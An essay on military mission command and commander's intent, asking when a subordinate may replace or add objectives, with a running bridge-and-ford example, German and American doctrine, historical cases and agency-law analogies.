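# Commander's Intent and Mission Command as a Justification for Goals a Subordinate Sets Itself

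## Military orders and the statement of purpose behind them

Mission command is an approach in which a commander tells a subordinate what to achieve and why, provides troops and equipment, and leaves most of the method to the subordinate. The American, British and Australian armies teach some version of it. It descends from a Prussian and German tradition called Auftragstaktik, literally "mission tactics".

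Commanders tell subordinates the purpose of an order mainly because plans in war tend to fail early. Knowing the purpose lets a subordinate carry on after the assigned task becomes pointless, sometimes by dropping the assigned objective and adopting one that nobody assigned. Officers have argued since the nineteenth century about when this is loyal service and when it is disobedience. Engineers who build unmanned vehicles and software agents now face a similar question, because some of their machines form new goals when a plan breaks down.

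### What an order contains

Suppose a battalion gives one of its companies, a unit of roughly 100 to 200 soldiers under a captain, this order: "Seize the bridge by the mill before 0600 in order to stop enemy reinforcements crossing the river." The company arrives to find the bridge in ruins and enemy trucks driving across a ford a little way upstream.

*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's main manual on the subject, lists five elements of a task: who, what, when, where and why. The order is short but covers all five. The "what" is the task the superior assigns, and the "why" is the purpose of that task, usually an effect the superior wants. The captain could complete the task without achieving the purpose if her soldiers occupied the rubble and reported the site secure on time, but the trucks still got through. A flood could also achieve the purpose without anyone touching the bridge.

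A full order also includes an end state and constraints. The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants when the operation is over. Here the battalion commander might want the enemy's reserves stuck on the far bank and friendly forces in control of the road from the river. A constraint is a limit the superior sets on action, and it binds even when breaking it would serve the purpose. For example, the battalion might forbid the company to cross to the far bank because friendly artillery will be firing there.

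Commanders also allot resources, which for the U.S. Army include information, forces, materiel and time, according to the tasks they assign. The captain has engineers with demolition charges because her task was a bridge, and nobody gave her anti-tank mines for a ford. A subordinate who changes the objective therefore has to pursue the new one with resources chosen for a different task.

American orders set all this out in five paragraphs with fixed names. "Situation" describes the enemy and friendly forces, "mission" states the task and purpose, "execution" explains the plan and each unit's part in it, "sustainment" deals with supplies and medical care, and "command and signal" covers who is in charge and how to communicate. A mission order, the kind that mission command calls for, uses the same layout. The difference lies in what its author leaves out: instructions on how to do the task,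 and anything that standing procedures already cover. (Every order also rests on expectations that its author never states, the implicit intent.)

### Mission command and commander's intent in current doctrine

The U.S. Army defines mission command as its way of exercising command and control that gives subordinates the power to make decisions and favours "decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". Command and control is the older and broader term for a commander's authority over forces and direction of them. The Army's manual explains decentralized execution as a delegation that lets subordinates make decisions and also "adjust their assigned tasks" when the situation changes fast.

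The 2019 manual, ADP 6-0, still appears to be the current edition. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph published that August, takes its definition of mission command directly from it. The previous edition, from 2012, had used "mission command" for a philosophy, a staff function and a system. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) attributes the revision to lessons learned since 2012. The manual acknowledges that the term had replaced "command and control" but often meant the same thing in practice, and that different generations of officers came to expect different things from it. So the Army brought back "command and control" as the general term and kept "mission command" for one way of doing it.

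Commander's intent is a short, plain statement of what an operation is for and what end state the commander wants, according to the definition the U.S. Army takes from the doctrine all the American services share. It should help subordinates achieve the commander's results without further orders, "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Commanders prepare it personally, deliver it face to face where they can, and keep it to a brief paragraph. It may list key tasks that the force as a whole must complete to reach the end state, such as controlling a particular piece of ground. The purpose it states is broader than the "why" in the mission sentence and connects the unit's operation to what the commander above is trying to do.

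The U.S. Army also wants soldiers two levels below a commander to remember the intent easily and understand it clearly, and each commander's intent has to fit within the intent of the commander two levels up. In the bridge example, the captain's company is part of a battalion, which is part of a brigade. Suppose the battalion's intent is to cut a nearby town off from the river, and the brigade's is to take the town and open the road junction behind it by nightfall.

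If the captain knows only her own purpose, stopping the crossing, she will try to block the ford, and if she gets there too late she has no goal left to pursue. Knowing the battalion's intent as well lets her see that a roadblock between the ford and the town would do nearly as well. If the trucks cross, ignore the town and make for the road junction, the town is still cut off and the battalion's aim is intact, so only an officer who knows what the brigade wants will recognise the danger. Each higher purpose can guide her when the one below it has failed or no longer fits. Neighbouring companies that know the same intent can also guess what she will do without hearing from her. Armies probably settle on two levels rather than four because purposes higher up, such as "win the campaign", are too general to guide a captain.

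Australia draws the lines differently. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) places mission command at one end of a spectrum, with prescriptive command, meaning detailed orders and tight personal direction, at the other. Mission command on this account is empowerment "in accordance with intent, direction and the mission assigned", and it is "not unrestricted freedom". The practical overlap with the American version is large. American commanders also tighten or loosen control to suit the situation, and seven of the eight Australian principles match the seven American ones almost word for word. The eighth is verification: subordinates regularly brief their understanding back to the commander, so that both can check that they mean the same thing. (The British Army's Centre for Army Leadership has a shorter formula, freedom of action "with a reason why and within a clear intent".)

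Whether a subordinate may replace an objective depends on which kind of command is in force, and that can change during an operation. The Australian Defence Force gives the example of the capture of Hamel in northern France in 1918. Lieutenant General John Monash, who commanded the Australian corps there, wanted tanks to lead the attack. His subordinates preferred to send the infantry in first behind a moving artillery barrage. Monash thought either plan would work and gave way. Once the fighting started, he insisted on one plan and one set of orders, so a battalion commander who saw a better objective partway through would not have been free to pursue it. Monash's troops took the village and the high ground in 93 minutes.

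Some Australian soldiers disagree with this account. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, the Australian Army treats all command as mission command, ranging from detailed to guided. On that view, Monash stayed within mission command and only moved towards its strict end.

### From Prussia to the 1982 manual

The U.S. Army's history of mission command begins with Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806, which it misdates to 1809. Prussian reformers then looked for a way to command large armies over wide battlefields. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, held that no plan is reliable much beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and that commanders should therefore issue only the most essential orders. According to the Army's history, the German regulations of 1888 made his thinking official.

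David Stahel, drawing on research by Stephan Leistenschneider, traces Auftragstaktik to the reforms that followed 1858, when Prince William became regent of Prussia and a cabinet order warned superiors against stepping in too early. The word appeared in print only in the 1890s, around the end of Moltke's life. Opponents of the approach favoured uniform procedures and feared that discipline would break down under fire if subordinates had so much latitude. Leistenschneider thinks they lost the argument only after the Germans had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, in time for the drill regulations of 1906.

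There is also a dispute over how much the Germans practised what they wrote. Marco Sigg studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found that independent action at the tactical level was the exception. Better radios and a habit of leading from the front let senior officers supervise their subordinates closely. A German training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at about 5 per cent. That figure is probably a rule of thumb rather than a count, but it hardly suggests that independent action was widespread. Sigg did find that senior officers were more inclined to exceed their orders, which he attributes partly to ambition, rivalry and resentment of higher authority.

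The U.S. Army was slow to adopt the idea. Its regulations of 1905 already warned that an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate". Jörg Muth, a historian of officer education, nonetheless argues that American observers in Europe had missed the German debate, and that the Army's schools did not produce the kind of officer the method needs. Interest in it revived much later. War on the Rocks recounts that generals including William DePuy and Donn Starry looked to how outnumbered German forces had fought on the Eastern Front. DePuy's 1976 edition of FM 100-5, the Army's manual on operations, taught Active Defense. The 1982 edition replaced that doctrine with AirLand Battle, a concept for mobile war against a larger enemy in Europe, with initiative as one of its four basic tenets. The term "mission command" entered the Army's manuals later.

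Some historians argue that the modern doctrine differs substantially from its German ancestor. In their view, Auftragstaktik was a whole command culture that rested on how the army selected and educated its officers, and an army cannot import that by changing how it writes orders. The US Army today also has some trouble following its own doctrine. In research projects discussed in War Room, an Army War College publication, students named peacetime bureaucracy as one of the things that inhibit mission command.

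German victories are therefore poor evidence that letting subordinates choose objectives works. If Sigg is right, the practice was rare among the junior leaders whom modern manuals most encourage to adopt it, and the senior officers who went beyond their orders did not always do so for their superior's sake. The case for the practice has to rest instead on an argument about uncertainty and purpose.

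### Four things a subordinate may choose

"Freedom of action" covers at least four different choices, and the bridge example can supply one of each.

- The means. The captain attacks the bridge from the south, in the dark, with two platoons forward and one in reserve.
- An intermediate step. She first takes a farmhouse that overlooks the bridge, though the order does not mention it.
- A replacement objective. She finds the bridge in ruins, gives it up, and goes for the ford.
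- An additional objective. In another version of the same morning the bridge is intact and she takes it. Then she notices the ford and sends a platoon to block that as well.

Popular summaries of mission command tend to describe only a subordinate's freedom to choose the means. The U.S. Army opens its discussion with General George Patton's advice to tell people what to do, never how, and let their ingenuity surprise you. The manual's example from the American Civil War describes about the same freedom. In 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant let Sherman choose how to do it, provided he sent in a plan early. In his reply, Sherman claimed that freedom but no other, promising not to let side issues draw him away from Grant's main plan.

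Choosing one's own means or intermediate steps causes little trouble in principle, because the assigned objective is still the measure of success. If a captain is ordered to take a bridge, the battalion commander can see whether the captain has it. If the captain replaces the bridge with another objective, the commander can judge the result only against the purpose of the order. If the captain adds an objective, the commander can still check the bridge, but the captain has diverted soldiers and ammunition from it when no failure of the plan required doing so. The rest of the discussion concerns these two harder cases, replacement and additional objectives.

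American doctrine includes cases in which subordinates choose their own objectives. The U.S. Army uses the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943 to illustrate initiative. Some 3,400 paratroopers were supposed to form a buffer ahead of an amphibious landing, but winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. Unable to pursue their assigned objectives, small groups picked new ones that served the same purpose. They attacked nearby enemy positions, cut communications lines and blocked roads, and German reports put their numbers at up to ten times the actual figure. The story shows clearly enough what the Army wants from its soldiers, but it is weak evidence, since the manual draws on an article from a popular military website, and a service that wants to encourage initiative has every reason to pick a case that ended well.

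The farmhouse counts as an intermediate step because the captain wants it only for the sake of the bridge. If she would still want it after the bridge had stopped mattering, it has become an additional objective. This can be hard for an outsider to judge because it depends on her reasons.

Whether something is a means or an objective also depends on rank. The bridge is the captain's objective, but to the battalion commander, who wants the town cut off, it is a means. When the captain swaps the bridge for the ford, she replaces her own objective and also changes the battalion's choice of means. This may be why the licence looks so natural to soldiers, because from above the subordinate is only adjusting the method. But the captain has made a choice of method that was the battalion commander's to make.

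### Warrant

The subordinate needs a warrant, meaning something that makes her adoption of a goal authorised and not merely useful or successful. The simplest warrant is an explicit order. If the battalion commander radios "take the ford instead", no further explanation is needed. It is harder to say what could authorise that goal when nobody has given the order.

A good result does not show that a subordinate had the authority to break a constraint. Suppose the captain ignores the ban on crossing the river, drives the enemy off from the far bank and stops the trucks, and by luck no friendly shell lands on her company. She has achieved the purpose in full, but she has also broken a constraint that existed to keep her soldiers out of their own side's fire. Her commander may be glad of the outcome and still relieve her of command.

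A real case of this kind occurred in 1866 at Königgrätz, the decisive battle of Prussia's war with Austria, when Prince Frederick Charles sent the Prussian First Army into a premature attack without authorisation. The attack nearly ended in disaster, but the Crown Prince's army arrived in time and Prussia won. Later writers have sometimes counted the battle as an early triumph of Auftragstaktik, but the victory does little to show that Frederick Charles was entitled to attack. By most accounts he did not understand Moltke's plan well and disliked the parts he did understand, so it is hard to argue that he was serving its purpose by other means.

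A justified decision can also fail. The captain might have excellent grounds for moving to the ford and arrive to find that the enemy has shifted to a third crossing. Her decision would still not be disobedience. Under the 1941 edition of FM 100-5, which the U.S. Army still quotes, an officer judges a decision by whether it will further the higher commander's intentions. The officer applies this test before acting, based on what they know at the time.

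Sigg observed that among German officers the boundary between acting in the spirit of a superior's intent and exceeding one's authority was thin and ill-defined. Armies attach conditions to any departure from orders, such as urgency and a broken radio link, which reduces the number of disputed cases. Even with these conditions, the captain at the river has to infer from the words "in order to stop enemy reinforcements crossing" that the ford now matters and the bridge does not. The claim that the same words also authorise her to go to the ford needs a separate argument.

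## When a subordinate may set a new objective

The captain's purpose still stands, but taking the ruined bridge no longer serves it. Armies have written rules for officers in her position, and they are stricter than the phrase "freedom of action" suggests. The U.S. Army would call a move to the ford disciplined initiative, which it defines as the "duty" to "exercise initiative within the constraints of the commander's intent" to reach the end state the commander wants.

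### The American rule

American soldiers follow their orders and the plan until they realise that neither fits the situation any longer. The U.S. Army names three triggers for initiative: a subordinate has no orders, her current orders no longer apply, or an opportunity or threat presents itself. In each case she is "required, not just permitted" to act. A captain who completes her task and then stays put because nobody told her to move has failed in her duty. The 1941 edition of FM 100-5 warned more harshly that inaction and neglected opportunities would bring "more severe censure than an error of judgment".

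Opportunity is the least restrictive reason for setting a new objective, because it can arise while the plan is working. In *Initiative and Intent*, a staff-college monograph from 1997, Ryan distinguishes a crisis, in which part of the plan fails and units take over one another's roles, from a catastrophe, in which the whole plan stops applying. He points out that an opportunity can make the plan just as irrelevant as a catastrophe does. In his example, an armoured team arrives to help breach the enemy's defences, finds a way round them, and could seize an important bridge a few kilometres away. Ryan thinks it should, but its commander will only see the chance if he knows that the brigade needs troops on the far side of the river. In Ryan's account of the American advance on Remagen in 1945, leaders became so absorbed in attacking the heavily defended bridge they had orders to take that they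 nearly ignored a second bridge that was open.

A subordinate may set a new objective only within the commander's intent. The U.S. Army wants her to consider whether her action will further the higher commander's intent, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of "desynchronizing the overall operation", meaning that units which had planned to act together no longer do. The main consideration is urgency. If she has time, she should describe the new situation to her commander and recommend a course of action. If she cannot reach him, or the chance will be gone before he answers, she must depart from her orders. If she is unsure whether to call him or act, she should act, provided the action falls within the intent. This rule relies heavily on her understanding the intent correctly.

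### The German rule

The best-known German version is in *Truppenführung* ("troop leading"), the army's field manual of 1933. Sonnenberger, a German lieutenant colonel, translates the passage in his study *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (2015). Under it, a leader bases his decision on his mission and the situation. If the mission no longer gives him enough to act on, or events have overtaken it, his decision must take account of that. Whoever changes a mission or fails to accomplish it "has to report this and takes sole responsibility for the results". He must also act at all times "within the framework of the whole".

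Other armies and other years produced different wordings, and the differences matter to the captain.

| Text | When a subordinate may change the objective | Duty to report | Who answers for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German drill regulations, 1906 | The author of the order cannot properly direct its execution, or events have overtaken it | Yes | The subordinate, fully |
| German combined-arms manual, 1921 | The mission no longer suffices, or events have overtaken it | None stated | The subordinate, fully |
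| *Truppenführung*, 1933 | The same as in 1921 | Yes | The subordinate alone |
| German staff-college teaching, in an American digest of 1942 | The mission has become impossible | Yes, at once | The subordinate, fully |
| U.S. Army, 2019 | No orders, orders that no longer apply, or an opportunity or threat | Yes, when able | The subordinate answers to her commander, who answers for her |

The narrowest of these is in the American Military Intelligence Service's *German Tactical Doctrine* (1942), which lets an officer change his mission when he cannot carry it out, "then and then only". His new mission must support the general scheme of manoeuvre. Read strictly, this would keep the captain at the bridge, because she can still occupy the site, even though doing so is pointless. Under the 1933 wording, she could set her mission aside because events have plainly overtaken it. According to its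 foreword, the booklet presents doctrine as taught at the German war academy, in a practical adaptation of *Truppenführung*, so the stricter phrase may have come from a cautious instructor.

Sonnenberger suggests that the 1933 manual added the duty to report because radio had made reporting easier. That can only be part of the explanation, because the 1906 regulations, in his own translation, already required a subordinate to report a departure from orders. The 1933 manual therefore restored a duty that the 1921 manual had left out.

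The two armies also divide the blame differently. The Germans put all of it on the officer who changed the mission. In the U.S. Army, subordinates answer to their commander for how they use delegated authority, but the commander remains "solely responsible and accountable" for what they do with it. If the captain's move goes wrong, the battalion commander has to explain it to brigade. The Army also tells commanders to stand behind honest mistakes, though the Army says this about mistakes made in training, before the unit goes into combat.

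Today's German army, the Bundeswehr, requires a "fundamental change in the situation" before a subordinate may set a new objective. Sonnenberger says this means that the conditions or assumptions behind the mission must have ceased to exist, the matter must be urgent, and the subordinate must be unable to get a decision from above in time. To test the first condition, he asks whether the commander would have given the same mission if he had known how things would turn out.

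### A checklist for departing from the assigned objective

No army prints its rules in quite this form, but together the American and German texts come down to six conditions.

- Trigger. The subordinate has no orders, her orders no longer fit, or a threat or opportunity has appeared that they did not foresee.
- Purpose. The new objective serves the purpose of her order or, if that purpose is out of reach, the intent of the commanders above her.
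- Constraints. She can pursue it without crossing a limit that her superior has set.
- Neighbours. The gain outweighs the disruption to other units that are counting on her to follow the plan.
- Report. She tells her commander beforehand if there is time, and otherwise as soon as she can.
- Responsibility. She accepts that she will have to answer for the change.

Whether an officer may set a new objective depends on what triggered the change, whether it serves her commander's purpose, whether it stays within his constraints, and how it affects neighbouring units. If she goes ahead, she must report her decision and answer for it. These duties are also a fair test of her motives, because an officer who would rather her commander did not find out probably suspects that he would have said no.

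Suppose first that the battalion's radio is silent. The captain's commander sent her to the bridge because he assumed the enemy would use it, but she can see that they are using the ford. He would not have sent her to the bridge if he had known. Blocking the ford stops the same trucks on the same morning, so it serves his purpose about as directly as any new objective could. The order forbids her to cross to the far bank, but she can fire on the ford from the near one. She should think about who expects to find her at the bridge, and perhaps leave a few soldiers there to meet them. Then she sends a runner to battalion and moves to the ford, as the American rule requires.

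The additional objective is harder to justify. In that version the bridge is intact, she holds it, and she also wants to send a platoon to the ford. The American trigger covers this, because enemy trucks at a ford are a threat that has presented itself. She fails the Bundeswehr's test at the start, because the commander would still have sent her to the bridge and her mission has not become impossible or pointless. The remaining question is whether she can hold the bridge with one platoon fewer. If her commander has other troops who could reach the ford, he is better placed to judge that than she is.

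#### When the radio works

Subordinates still take initiative when they have a working radio. Ryan thinks initiative is probably more common when communications are good, since most of it consists of small decisions that nobody would bother a commander with. But a radio lets subordinates report before acting, and the U.S. Army wants them, when they can, to announce what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander specifically forbids it. So the captain radios that the bridge is down, trucks are crossing at the ford and she is moving to block it, and she starts moving. Her commander can then stop her, send mines, or warn the neighboring company.

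The Bundeswehr's rule is stricter here. If an answer can reach the subordinate in time to be useful, one of the rule's conditions is not met, and she should wait for the answer. In practice the two armies may not differ much, because a commander who hears such a message will usually reply within a minute or two.

Suppose the captain's commander replies, "No, stay where you are." He now knows about the bridge and the trucks, so she can no longer argue that he would have decided differently if he had known. He may have aircraft on the way to the ford, or he may be wrong. She can still object, but she no longer has grounds to set a new objective, because his latest order takes account of the facts that made the earlier one obsolete.

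#### When the ford lies in another unit's area

Armies draw boundaries between units partly to stop them shooting at each other. If the ford is in the area of the company on the captain's right, that company may have mined the approach, registered artillery on it or set an ambush. Her move might get her soldiers killed by their own side, even though it would serve the purpose.

She should therefore call the other company first. It may be able to block the ford itself, in which case she does not need a new objective. If she cannot reach the company, a roadblock on her own side of the boundary, between the ford and the town, is worse than holding the ford but much safer for everyone. The U.S. Army hopes neighbouring commanders will trust one another enough to adjust when one of them uses initiative, and it wants map graphics with enough reference points for units to coordinate a departure from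 the plan. But the trust and the graphics help only if the neighbours learn about the departure.

General Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz showed the danger on a large scale in August 1870. He commanded the Prussian First Army, which had orders to strike the French in the flank while the Second Army held them in front. Sonnenberger recounts that Steinmetz instead marched straight at the French at Spicheren. Although his attack fit the general aim of fighting the French, his troops blocked the roads meant for the Second Army, cut its leading units off from its main body and spoiled the plan to encircle the enemy near the frontier. Moltke responded by letting only the royal headquarters assign or change the armies' roads.

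#### When a prohibition blocks the only useful move

Suppose the near bank is marsh, and the captain can block the ford only from the far bank, where the battalion has forbidden her to go because of friendly artillery. The trigger is present and the purpose is clear, but the ban still binds her, so crossing would fail the checklist's third condition. She can ask for permission to cross and meanwhile do what she can from the near bank.

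The decision is harder if the reason for the ban seems to be gone. She might learn, for example, that the guns have moved to another sector. A prohibition is part of an order, and an order can stop fitting the situation, so the American wording arguably lets her treat the ban as outdated along with the bridge objective. But she should want far better evidence for this than for abandoning the bridge, because she can see that the bridge is ruined but cannot know every reason for the ban. The commander may have had a second reason that he did not write down. A mistake about the guns would also put her company under its own side's shells, while a mistake about the ford would only waste a morning.

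The U.S. Army expects every action to comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and no commander's purpose lets a subordinate set these aside. The law can also require a subordinate to disobey. German soldiers, for example, must refuse an order that would make them commit a crime. Sonnenberger rightly distinguishes this duty from initiative, because it doesn't depend on whether the order still serves its purpose.

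### Acting without orders and acting against them

An officer acts without orders when no order she has received covers the situation. If she does something an order forbids, or doesn't do something it requires, she is acting against it. The captain who leaves the bridge for the ford is acting against her orders in a mild way, and doctrine allows this.

Senior officers sometimes go further in what they say. Lieutenant General Robert Brown ran the centre responsible for U.S. Army doctrine when he wrote the foreword to *Mission Command in the 21st Century* (Finney and Klug, 2016). In it, he endorses retired general James Dubik's view that units must be able to act "not only in the absence of orders but also contrary to orders" when the situation requires it. In the same sentence, Dubik asks for leaders who use initiative properly "within the senior's intent". Brown adds that when a subordinate's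 solution falls outside the intent, the senior officer coaches him back inside it, and holds him to account if he keeps missing it.

In *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent*, Downes (1993), then a captain in the Marine reserve, objected to teaching U.S. Marines that accomplishing the mission came first. When a mission lost its point in battle, he argued, only those "smart enough to disobey the order" and lucky enough to find another way to win would succeed. He wanted the Marine Corps to teach instead that supporting the commander's intent came first, so that the same action would count as obedience. This mostly shifts the difficulty to interpreting the intent. A Marine who misread it would believe he was obeying while he did the opposite of what his commander wanted.

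In each of these texts, the superior who gave the order does not know what the subordinate knows. The German regulations of 1906 required a subordinate to disobey when events had made the order out of date or when the superior could not properly direct what was happening. Constantin von Alvensleben, a general in the Prussian Guards, was in roughly this position at Königgrätz in 1866. Sonnenberger reports that Alvensleben had just been ordered to take up defensive positions and go no further when a hard-pressed division asked him for help. He marched without waiting for new orders, and the king gave him Prussia's highest decoration for bravery. None of the manuals discussed here clearly permits a subordinate to overrule a superior who has heard the new facts and said no.

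The case of Lieutenant General Hans Graf von Sponeck falls very close to that line. In December 1941 his troops were holding the Kerch peninsula in the Crimea against Soviet landings while the rest of Erich von Manstein's Eleventh Army besieged Sevastopol. Sponeck twice asked for permission to pull back to the narrow neck of the peninsula, and Manstein refused both times. On 29 December the Soviets landed in strength at Feodosia and threatened to cut him off. Sponeck reported that he was withdrawing and then withdrew. Manstein's order to halt never reached Sponeck's command post. A tribunal under Hermann Göring sentenced him to death, but Hitler reduced the sentence to six years in prison. Heinrich Himmler had him killed in 1944, while he was still a prisoner.

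Sponeck's lawyer built the defence on three questions: what the situation was when Manstein refused, how it had changed by the time Sponeck withdrew, and whether Sponeck could assume that his decision fitted his commander's general idea of the operation. On this argument, a refusal covers only the situation that the superior had in mind when he gave it. This seems right, but it made the defence heavily dependent on the broken radio link. If the order to halt had arrived, Manstein would have been refusing with knowledge of the Feodosia landing, and the lawyer could not have argued that the situation had changed since the refusal. Manstein later suspected that Sponeck had cut the link deliberately. Sponeck's operations officer, who was not a neutral witness, blamed the weather, a wrecked telephone exchange and a shortage of radios.

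Sonnenberger would also excuse Sponeck on the ground that a commander may disobey to save his troops from losses out of all proportion to what they could achieve. He admits that no manual contains this rule, but presents it as a logical extension of the rules the manuals do contain. In a postwar account that also served to explain his own conduct, Manstein wrote that subordinates had the right to act on their own authority when necessary, and that he had often done so himself, even against Hitler.

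Heinz Guderian's behaviour in France in May 1940 is harder to defend, although it worked. His superior, Ewald von Kleist, ordered him to halt his tanks so that the infantry could catch up. Guderian ignored the order, asked to be relieved when Kleist confronted him, and had his command back within hours. His new orders were to leave his command post where it was and send only strong reconnaissance units forward. According to Sonnenberger, Guderian went forward anyway and ran a cable back to his command post, which kept his advance hidden from German signals intelligence. He may well have understood the campaign better than his superiors, but they knew what he wanted and had limited him to reconnaissance, and he responded by hiding how far he had gone.

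### François in East Prussia

General Hermann von François commanded the German I Corps in East Prussia in August 1914, when two Russian armies invaded. According to Sonnenberger, the German plan was to let the Russians come deep into the province, where the Masurian Lakes would keep their armies apart and the Germans could defeat them one at a time. François disliked giving up Prussian soil. Hear Myself Talk History's *General Francois will withdraw when he has defeated the Russians!* says he had long doubted the plan to make a stand on the Angerapp river, and moved his corps well forward of it, close to the frontier. The title is his reported reply when the army commander, Maximilian von Prittwitz, ordered him back. He attacked instead. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Gumbinnen to Tannenberg* (2019), the attack resulted in some 3,000 prisoners and seven lost guns, and he then had to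 fall back anyway.

Judged by the checklist, this was a poor departure, although François suffered no consequences for it. The Russians were advancing as the Germans had expected, and the attack arguably worked against the purpose, which was to draw them in. The Germans had discussed before the war whether an early blow would improve the odds for the main battle, and François had supported the idea. If that was his reason for attacking, he was reopening an old argument rather than responding to a new fact. He also broke a direct order and fought well in front of the line on which the army meant to stand. He did not tell his superiors beforehand, and Sonnenberger recounts that army headquarters learned of the battle only when the corps artillery asked for more ammunition.

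Prittwitz soon lost his nerve and wanted to retreat behind the Vistula, and the high command replaced him with Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff. The new commanders turned most of the army against the Russian Second Army in the south. François, who was to attack its left flank, delayed on his own judgment, and Ludendorff had to press him twice before he moved. In the usual telling, he then ignored an order to turn north and drove east instead, which helped to close the ring around the Russians in the battle the Germans named Tannenberg. People most often credit him for this move, and it is also the one he could best defend, because if he could see the Russians retreating across his front, driving east served Ludendorff's plan of encirclement better than the order did.

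The victory does not retroactively authorise François's earlier disobedience. It came nearly two weeks after the fight at the frontier, under different commanders and against a different Russian army. François was also only one of its causes. 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the war, attributes the outcome to luck and accident, poor coordination among the Russian commands, and the endurance of individual units. François may also have helped create some of the credit he receives. Zimmermann observes in *Einleitung*, the introduction to a German study of the battle, that the men who had commanded there, including François, did much to shape the German account of it.

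Success also comes too late to guide a subordinate's decision, which is why Sonnenberger wants armies to set the limits of initiative in advance. He concludes from his cases that before the 1950s the one enduring truth for a German commander who acted independently was that success justified everything, but his own evidence is more mixed. In 1864 Prince Friedrich Karl attacked the Danish fortifications at Missunde a day early on his own initiative and failed, with nearly 200 casualties. The General Staff later published the episode as an example of sound judgment. Sponeck was sentenced to death for a withdrawal that Sonnenberger considers entirely reasonable on professional grounds. The General Staff of Moltke's day wanted bold commanders and could praise one who had lost, whereas Hitler wanted nobody to retreat and Sponeck's judges made an example of him.

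## Why a stated purpose might authorise a goal nobody assigned

American and German rules both let the captain leave the bridge for the ford. It is less obvious why the words "in order to stop enemy reinforcements crossing the river" should give her authority over a place her commander never mentioned. The reasoning probably runs like this:

1. The battalion commander has the right to decide what the company fights for.
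2. He told the captain to take the bridge because he wanted to stop the reinforcements.
3. Events have broken the connection, so taking the bridge will no longer stop them.
4. The captain can see this and her commander cannot.
5. Asking him first would cost too much.
6. Blocking the ford would stop the reinforcements without crossing any limit he has set.
7. He agreed in advance that she could change the objective in circumstances like these.

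If all seven are true, she goes to the ford on his authority. The first six are reasons a sensible commander would want her to go. The seventh, which is the easiest to leave out, is the only one about permission he has actually given.

### The commander's authority and his reasons

Few soldiers would dispute the first premise, but it limits what a stated purpose can authorise, because a commander can pass on only the authority he has. Lawyers apply the same principle to agents, people who act on someone else's behalf. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) comes from a summary of American law that courts often follow. Under its rules, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and some acts cannot be delegated. So if the brigade has reserved the far bank for another battalion, her commander's purpose cannot authorise the captain to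 go there, however well the move would serve it.

The second premise is true of most orders but usually incomplete. The battalion commander may also want the bridge because his supply trucks have to cross it tomorrow, or because a company at the mill is close enough to act as his reserve. He wrote down one reason because orders are short. A captain who goes to the ford serves that reason but may defeat another. She can't rule this out, but she can ask herself what else the bridge was good for. A ruined bridge has fewer unstated uses than an intact one, which is partly why it is easier to defend abandoning an objective that can no longer serve its purpose than taking soldiers away from one that still can.

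### When the task no longer serves the purpose

If the bridge is in ruins, or the enemy holds it too strongly for one company, the purpose still stands and the captain needs a different objective to achieve it. If a flood has already stopped the trucks, or the enemy has given up the town, there is no reason to set a new objective at the river.

In agency law, an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that she should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree to her acting. Under that rule, the captain loses her authority to risk lives for the bridge when she sees it in ruins, but she does not gain authority to fight somewhere else. Similarly, a builder hired to mend a roof who finds that the house has burned down may not start work on the owner's barn, even if the owner plainly wants somewhere dry to keep things.

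The fourth premise is true of only a few facts. The captain knows that the bridge is down and that trucks are using the ford. Her commander knows where the reserves are, what the brigade has just told him and which aircraft are on their way, all of which bears on whether her company should be at the ford. Nor does her better view of the river give her authority. A farmer who has watched the trucks all morning may know the river better than any soldier there, but he cannot order the company to the ford. The captain's view gives her commander a reason to delegate the decision to her.

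Whether asking costs too much depends on how long an answer takes. Suppose a truck crosses every minute and a runner needs an hour each way to reach the battalion. Waiting for an answer lets 120 trucks through, whereas with a working radio the figure might be two or three. Against this she has to set the chance that her commander would have stopped her for a good reason. Roughly, she should move without asking when

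D > p × H

where D is the damage done by waiting, p is the chance that he would have stopped her, and H is the harm his answer would have prevented. She will find p hard to estimate, because it depends on the things she cannot see. She should also leave one item out of D. An officer who expects a refusal may come to think of the refusal as a cost of asking, when it is the main benefit. And even if the sum comes out clearly in favour of going, it only shows that going is prudent. The farmer could do the same sum.

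### A purpose broad enough to cover anything

One objection to the sixth premise is that a broad purpose can authorise almost any goal. Only a few objectives would stop trucks crossing one stretch of river, but nearly any attack would serve the purpose of defeating the enemy in the province. Steinmetz could have defended his march on Spicheren by citing a purpose that broad. An inventive officer can also connect a remote goal to a narrow purpose by adding steps. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a teaching text for law students, asks whether someone told by a friend to fix a car's brakes may open a research laboratory to develop better ones, since this would in a way serve the friend's purpose.

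The Restatement deals with this by limiting the kind of act as well as its aim. An agent may do what the principal's words or conduct imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives" as the agent reasonably understands them. A driver delivering a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console. In another of the casebook's examples, a woman's relatives authorise her to settle a lawsuit with a man who cuts timber on the family's land. Giving him the land would end the lawsuit, but a reasonable person in her position would hardly conclude that the family had authorised her to give it away.

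On the same reasoning, the captain can justify the ford more easily than a raid on the enemy's headquarters ten kilometres away. The raid might stop more trucks, but it would also commit her company to an operation of a different size, with losses her commander never considered. Commanders can help by saying how much they are willing to lose. Colonel Bernd Horn of the Canadian army, writing in *Command Intent*, a volume edited by Stouffer and Farley (2008), includes acceptable risk in a commander's intent alongside the reason for the operation and the end state. Subordinates can help by appealing to the lowest purpose that still applies, because more objectives would serve each higher purpose, from the river to the town to the brigade's road junction.

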